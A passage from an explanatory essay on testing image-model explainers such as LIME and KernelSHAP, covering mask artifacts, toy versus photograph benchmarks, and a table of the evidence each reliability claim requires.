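Masks can cause the same reversal when a network responds to the edges of a patch. In a network trained on simple shapes, removing the object might lower the output by 0.4, and placing a patch on empty background might lower it by 0.3. The map would then mark the background almost as strongly as the object. In a network trained on cluttered photographs, the same patch might lower the output by only 0.02. If removing the object still lowered it by 0.4, the map would mark the object 20 times as strongly as the background. In that case, failure on the simple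 shapes would be weak evidence of failure on photographs. Jain, Salman and colleagues found that masks can also distort a network's output on photographs, so the experimenter has to measure the effect in both settings.

On a plain background, a patch hides nothing, so any change in the model's output comes from the patch itself. In a photograph, the experimenter can use the background check from the X-ray study. If replacing an area with realistic content leaves the output unchanged but covering it with grey does not, the effect comes mainly from the grey patch.

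The reply also fails when the ground truth is wrong or when the explainer's settings made the toy case hard, as when LIME has to score thousands of single pixels. A failure on a toy case counts against an explainer on photographs only if its cause is also present in photographs, so that cause has to be found first.

Some experiments lie between toy images and ordinary photographs. Yang and Kim (2019), as described by Gevaert and colleagues, pasted photographed objects into photographed scenes and trained networks to name either the object or the scene. Gevaert and colleagues used adversarial patches, small patterns designed to change a network's answer. The network answered differently without the patch, so at least part of the patch must affect the answer. Explainers that produce coarse maps, including LIME and KernelSHAP, tended to find the patches best. But the network may need only a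 few of a patch's pixels, which would put a precise map at a disadvantage. The patches also have strong contrasts, so an explainer that marks whatever stands out would do well too.

### What evidence would each claim need?

Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers have relied too much on persuasive pictures and too little on predictions that could turn out false. They ask for specific hypotheses, numerical measurements, a baseline such as an edge detector, and tests with people when a method is meant for people. As an example, they make a vague claim about neurons more precise in several steps, and the same can be done for claims about explainers.

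A claim about LIME is more useful when it includes a cause that can be tested against a rival explanation. "LIME struggles with complex pictures" is too vague to test, and a single example would confirm "LIME sometimes misses small objects" without explaining it. A better claim is that LIME's maps spread beyond small objects because superpixels merge them with their surroundings. If so, smaller superpixels should put more of the importance inside the object. If the cause is instead too few samples, more samples should help with the superpixels unchanged, and smaller superpixels should make the map noisier. Researchers can test both explanations on shapes and on photographs, which also shows whether the cause carries over.

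The table applies this approach to common claims about reliability.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer always marks what the model uses | A proof that covers every model in question | One model with a known rule for which it fails |
| It fails on fewer than 3% of photographs | At least 100 independent photographs of the intended kind, known answers and no failures | A failure rate above 3% in a larger sample |
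| Texture, size or contrast causes its errors | A change in that property alone, with the model's outputs recorded | The same errors when the property stays fixed |
| It is more accurate than another explainer | The same fill and comparable computing time, on several networks and scores | A ranking that reverses with the seed, score or settings |
| Its ranking carries over to transformers | Several networks of each kind, matched in size, with a measured ground truth | Little correlation between the rankings |
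| Its map shows which features predict the label | A test of the data, and maps from several equally accurate models | An equally accurate model that doesn't use the feature |
| Its map shows that the network uses the background | A realistic change of background, with the outputs recorded | Outputs that stay the same after many such changes |
| Its maps help people predict the model | A controlled experiment with and without maps | Equally good predictions without the maps |

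Leavitt and Morcos cite two early experiments for the last claim. In 2017, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that saliency maps did not help people predict the behavior of a model that answers questions about pictures. In 2020, Alqaraawi and colleagues found that maps helped people only slightly in predicting a network's output for new images.
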